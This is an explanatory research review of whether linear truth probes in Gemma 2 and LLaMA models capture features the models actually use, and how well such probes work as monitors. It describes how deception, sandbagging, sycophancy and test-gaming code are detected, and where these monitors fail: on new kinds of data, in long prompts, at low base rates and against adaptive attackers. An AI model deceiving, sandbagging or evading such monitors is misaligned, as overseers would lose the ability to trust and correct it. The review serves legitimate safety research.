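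## Truth in Gemma 2: which parts of a working probe the model uses

A probe could identify the task perfectly from one of Llama's activations, but replacing that activation did not change what Llama did. Probes for truth have done better in causal tests, because shifting an activation along the probe's direction can change whether a model labels a statement true or false. But a probe's direction combines many features, and the model may respond to only some of them.

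### Truth directions that pass a causal test

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes on LLaMA-2 models to tell true statements about cities from false ones. They then had the models judge statements about the meanings of Spanish words. As a model processed each statement, they shifted the activations at the end of the statement along the probe's direction, just far enough to give the average false statement the same probe score as the average true one.

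Let D be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over a group of statements. The effect of shifting the false statements is

effect = (D after the shift − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 0 means that the shift did nothing, and an effect of 1 means that it made the model as confident in false statements as in true ones. The table gives results for LLaMA-2-13B. Logistic regression is the usual way to train a linear probe with two labels. The alternative takes the difference between the average activations for each label.

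| Training data | Direction | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Difference between averages | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities, with negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities, with negations | Difference between averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference between averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The truth probes classified the statements about Spanish words with very similar accuracy, so accuracy could not have predicted the difference between 0.13 and 0.77. The earlier example with two noisy coordinates shows how this can happen. The class averages were (2, 1) and (−2, −1), and the best probe pointed along (1, 8). Shifting (−2, −1) along that direction until its probe score matches that of the other average gives (−1.69, 1.46). This changes the probe's classification but barely changes the first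 coordinate, so if a model uses the first coordinate, its output would barely change. Shifting along the difference between the averages instead gives (2, 1), the average of the other class.

The direction in the last row of the table came from text that was neither true nor false and differed only in how likely the final word was. It still had an effect of 0.70, perhaps because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the statements about Spanish words. An effect on the verdict therefore shows that the model responds to a direction, but not that the direction represents truth.

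Probes trained only on affirmative statements often fail on negated ones, such as "Berlin is not the capital of Germany". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this with two directions, a general one (g) and one that depends on whether the statement is negated (q):

h ≈ average + t·g + t·p·q

Here t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. True and false affirmative statements therefore differ along g + q, and true and false negated ones differ along g − q. If g and q are equal in length and at right angles, so are g + q and g − q, and a probe trained on one kind of statement can't classify the other.

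Bürger and colleagues' detector, which uses only g, detected simple lies with 95 per cent accuracy and more complex ones with 82 per cent. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader asked whether g might be a combination of other features, and the person who replied conceded that it might.

### Splitting the direction into features

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split this general truth direction into parts and tested which of them affect Gemma-2-9B. They gave the model factual statements and told it to judge them incorrectly, following the set-up in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025). At layer 20, the direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Projecting it out changed 18.1 per cent of Gemma's answers, so the probe as a whole passes a causal test here too.

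To split the direction, they used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild activations from a long list of directions:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each direction d is a feature, f is its strength in the current activation, and b is a constant vector. Training favours having only a few strengths above zero at once. Researchers hope that each feature then corresponds to one recognisable property, which a single coordinate of the activation rarely does. The autoencoder for this layer has 16,384 features.

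If w is the probe's direction, feature i contributes fᵢ(w·dᵢ) to the probe's score. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features in two ways:

- By alignment, the size of w·dᵢ. This measures how much the probe's score would change if the feature became stronger.
- By gradient, the average size of the slope of M with respect to fᵢ. M is the True/False margin, meaning the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False".

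Only two of the 16 features most aligned with the probe were also among the 16 with the steepest gradients. The top 100 in each ranking shared 12. Both overlaps were small, though far larger than the 0.02 and 0.61 features expected by chance. Across all features, the rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.10.

### Deleting matched sets of features

Tiwari and colleagues then deleted features by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activation and running the remaining layers. They compared features near the top of both rankings (shared), features near the top of the alignment ranking only (probe-only), and the same number of random features. Deleting shared features changed 13 per cent of Gemma's answers with 16 features and 27 per cent with 54. Deleting probe-only features changed 6 per cent, and deleting random ones changed 1 per cent.

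They also selected features with a method that accounts for each feature's strength. They trained a mask, a weight between 0 and 1 for each feature, to reproduce the probe's score from as few features as possible, then deleted the 16 features with the highest weights. The table compares sets of 16 features, averaged over five repetitions. The last column gives the relative change in the probe's score.

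| Deleted features | Answers changed (%) | Change in probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by the mask | 17.6 | 0.399 |
| Shared | 12.1 | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 0.164 |
| Steepest gradient | 5.4 | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.002 |

The 16 most aligned features changed the probe's score more than three times as much as the shared ones did, but changed only half as many answers. This is the paper's main evidence that the features a probe weights most heavily need not be the ones the model uses.

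### Checking that the answers are still answers

Tiwari and colleagues count an answer as changed when the margin M changes sign. This can happen even if the model has broken down, because M can be calculated when the most likely next word is neither "True" nor "False". They therefore checked whether the model still output one of these two words, and it always did.

The check rules out gibberish, but a model so damaged that it answered "False" to everything would also pass. However, deleting the most aligned features removed 13.9 per cent of the activation's length and changed fewer answers than deleting the shared features, which removed only 5.7 per cent, so general damage is unlikely to explain the difference between the two sets.

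The random control is weaker because most features in a sparse autoencoder have zero strength in any given activation, so deleting 16 random ones usually removes almost nothing. A fairer comparison would delete random features of similar strength.

### Why most answers changed from True to False

In one run with 800 statements, Gemma answered "True" 710 times before the deletion. Deleting the shared features changed 86 of these answers (12.1 per cent) to "False" and only 4 of the other 90 (4.4 per cent) to "True". Tiwari and colleagues explain that the shared features carry the probe's truth signal, so removing them takes away evidence for "True". There were also nearly eight times as many "True" answers to change, which accounts for part of the difference in counts but not for the difference in rates.

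Gemma's factual accuracy fell from 40.3 to 33.0 per cent, a net loss of 58 correct answers. Since 90 answers changed in all, 74 must have gone from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right. At least 70 of the 86 changes to "False" were therefore on true statements, even though Gemma had answered "True" to more false statements than true ones.

This fits the explanation that the deletion removed evidence of truth, but a general push towards "False" could also have produced it. The instruction to answer incorrectly already pushes true statements towards "False", so Gemma's margins on them were probably smaller, and those answers would then change first. Comparing true and false statements with equal margins would help to decide between the two explanations.

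### Was the shared set bound to do better?

The shared features had to rank highly by gradient, which measures how strongly the answer responds to a feature, so their larger effect on the answer is partly a result of how they were selected. Tiwari and colleagues also ranked the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. In that test, the shared set changed 12.2 per cent of answers, the probe-only set 8.5 per cent and the random set 1.0 per cent. Splitting the data guards against features that ranked highly by chance, but it doesn't remove the advantage that selection by gradient gives the shared set. The gap between the shared and probe-only sets is also much smaller in this test than in the main result.

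Selection by gradient can't be the whole explanation, since the features with the steepest gradients changed only 5.4 per cent of answers. To a first approximation, deleting a feature changes the margin by

−fᵢ × (slope of M with respect to fᵢ)

The gradient ranking ignores a feature's strength, so it places a feature whose deletion changes nothing (slope 0.9, strength 0) above one whose deletion lowers the margin by 1 (slope 0.2, strength 5). It also ignores the sign of the slope, so a set can contain features whose effects cancel. In the cumulative deletion of shared features, the share of changed answers peaked at 31 per cent with 96 features and fell to 10 per cent with 126, because the lowest-ranked features pushed the margin the other way.

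Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the shared set works well because it keeps only features that are "both active and aligned". The way they built the set doesn't guarantee this, since neither ranking measures how active a feature is. They report a correlation of only 0.07 between the gradient ranking and the features' average strength.

The mask is better evidence because its training used only the probe's score, not the model's answer. Its 16 features changed 17.6 per cent of answers, almost as many as projecting out the whole direction. The features that produce the probe's score therefore seem to affect the model's answers, and the alignment ranking identified them poorly because it did not account for their strength. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their conclusion. Their results do not show that this truth probe relies mainly on information that Gemma does not use. Even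 the probe-only features, which had no advantage from the gradient ranking, changed more answers than random ones.

### What the autoencoder leaves out

The autoencoder's reconstruction has an average cosine similarity of 0.89 to the original activation, and its squared error is 21 per cent on a normalised scale. Deleting a feature does not remove this error or any information about truth that the error contains. A refit check would show how much of that information is still readable.

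In a second case, the autoencoder's reconstruction error contained most of what the probe used. Tiwari and colleagues took a published probe for Qwen3-8B that detects code written to pass the visible tests by hard-coding the answers. Only 26 per cent of the probe's margin survived in the reconstruction. Deleting aligned features changed about a third of the probe's predictions on the reconstruction, but almost none on the real activations. They therefore drew no conclusions about behaviour from this case.

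The features a probe reads can also depend on how it is trained. Tiwari and colleagues tried logistic regression on the truth data with different penalties on large weights. Training accuracy stayed between 98 and 100 per cent, but only about 4 of the 30 most heavily weighted features were the same with the strongest penalty as with no penalty. They chose the general truth direction for their main experiment partly because it doesn't require choosing a penalty.

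Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, made a similar comparison in the smaller Gemma-2-2B. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but reconstruct the output of an MLP block instead of an activation. They traced which features led to a probe's score and which led to the model's next word, then deleted each group.

| Next word changed (%) | Truthfulness | Toxicity |
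|---|---|---|
| Features traced only from the probe | 25 | 0 |
| Features traced from both | 67 | 38 |
| Features traced only from the next word | 100 | 100 |

The last row is unsurprising because Palit and colleagues had selected those features for their influence on the next word. The toxicity result is more informative because deleting the probe's features reduced its score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the next word in any prompt. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, as it was in the larger Gemma model. However, deleting features could change the next word without changing the model's judgement about truth, or could affect later text even if the next word stays the same.

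### Adding a direction and removing it

Marks and Tegmark added a direction to the activations, while Tiwari and colleagues removed one. The two tests can give different results, because adding a direction can change the answer even if the model doesn't normally use it.

A 2026 forum post recommends that anyone who relies on a safety probe to control behaviour also check whether removing the probe's direction reduces that behaviour. The post reports tests on refusals and on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In Gemma 2, adding or subtracting the difference between averages steered refusals as expected, but removing that direction raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points. Removing the logistic-regression direction did reduce refusals. In Llama 3, only removing the difference between averages reduced sycophancy.

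The post is an informal report and needs replication. It claims an AUROC of at least 0.91 for every direction but lists one of 0.49, and the threshold for its proposed procedure was chosen on the same data used for evaluation. Removal is a sensible extra test, but it does not prove use, although the post treats it as proof. Kumar and colleagues showed that removing a property can harm a model that never used it, and Jiang showed that a property can remain readable after one direction is removed.

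A truth probe can also fail the removal test. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a linear probe on Minerva-7B separated true from false premises with 77 per cent accuracy. Removing the probe's direction restored the correct answer in none of 25 prompts where the model had suppressed it, while removing a direction tied to the false answer restored it in 11.

Steering can also change a model's judgement without much effect on what it writes. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B along directions for deception. On role-play dialogues, the strongest shift moved the model's judgement of whether a dialogue was deceptive by 35 per cent of the gap between honest and deceptive examples. But when another model rated how deceptive Llama's own replies were on a scale from 1 to 10, steering changed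 the rating by at most 1.3 points.

### When a probe only has to detect

An alarm needs reliable scores on new data, whether or not the model uses the feature. A direction that provides them may still be useless for steering. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found directions that predicted truth across very different kinds of statement. Steering Llama 3.1 8B along the most general one slightly reduced its preference for correct answers, while directions specific to one kind of statement mostly increased it. The average changes in log-probability were small, at −0.07 and +0.05 respectively. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be useful for monitoring but not for steering.

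A change in the data is a harder problem for detectors. *When Benchmarks Lie* tested detectors of malicious prompts by leaving whole datasets out of the training data. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* tested deception probes on new scenarios such as sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. The table compares these two 2026 studies with results from Bajwa and Poesio and from Ying and colleagues. All scores are AUROCs.

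| Study | What the probe detects | Data like the training data | New kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bajwa and Poesio | Deception | 1.000 | 0.722 |
| *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) | Malicious prompts | 0.997 | 0.912 |
| *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) | Sandbagging | 0.869 | 0.606 |
| Ying and colleagues | Truth, then sycophantic lies | above 0.95 | about 0.55 |

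The 0.722 is the best score any of five probes achieved on two new datasets combined. In one dataset, as in the training data, the answers were identical and only the described situation determined whether they were deceptive. The best probe scored 0.992 there. In the other dataset, the answers differed, and the best score was 0.706.

A probe can score low on new data even when the activations contain the information. In the sandbagging study, the 0.869 comes from a probe trained on sandbagging data and restricted to the 100 directions along which the activations vary most. The activations therefore contained the information, but the transferred probe had learned the wrong direction. Ying and colleagues likewise recovered high scores on sycophantic lies by training on all their kinds of data together.

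More varied training data does not always solve the problem. Azizian (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reports that even mixtures of probes and tasks failed to produce a detector that worked across tasks. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a general deception probe improved the AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. They chose these probes after seeing the results, so the second figure is closer to an upper limit than to what a user could expect.

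Some detectors transfer better. *DRIFT* (2026) trained a detector of factual errors on one dataset at a time and tested it on others, without choosing a new layer for each. Most AUROCs were between 0.75 and 0.93 when the detector had access to both the question and the answer.

Even a high score may not be enough when the behaviour is rare. The probes in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses at a threshold that also flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses. If 100 of 100,000 responses were deceptive, a probe with those rates would catch at least 95 of them but also flag 999 honest ones, so more than nine in ten flagged responses would be honest. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider such probes promising but not yet a robust defence.

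Probes can also work less well on longer text. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that truth directions transferred well between short conversations ending in a lie, but poorly to longer ones. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found the same problem in probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One reason is that some probes average their scores over all tokens, so a few high scores count for less in a long prompt. If ten harmful tokens score 4 each and all others score −1, the average is 1.5 in a prompt of 20 tokens but −0.95 in a prompt of 1,000. Taking the highest score instead gives 4 for both prompts, and Kramár and colleagues built new probes around this idea.

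They found that broad generalisation also required varied training data. When a language model handled the 8 per cent of cases where the probe's confidence was lowest, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the margin of error was wide. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini that were informed by this work. The methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt their prompts to get past the detector.
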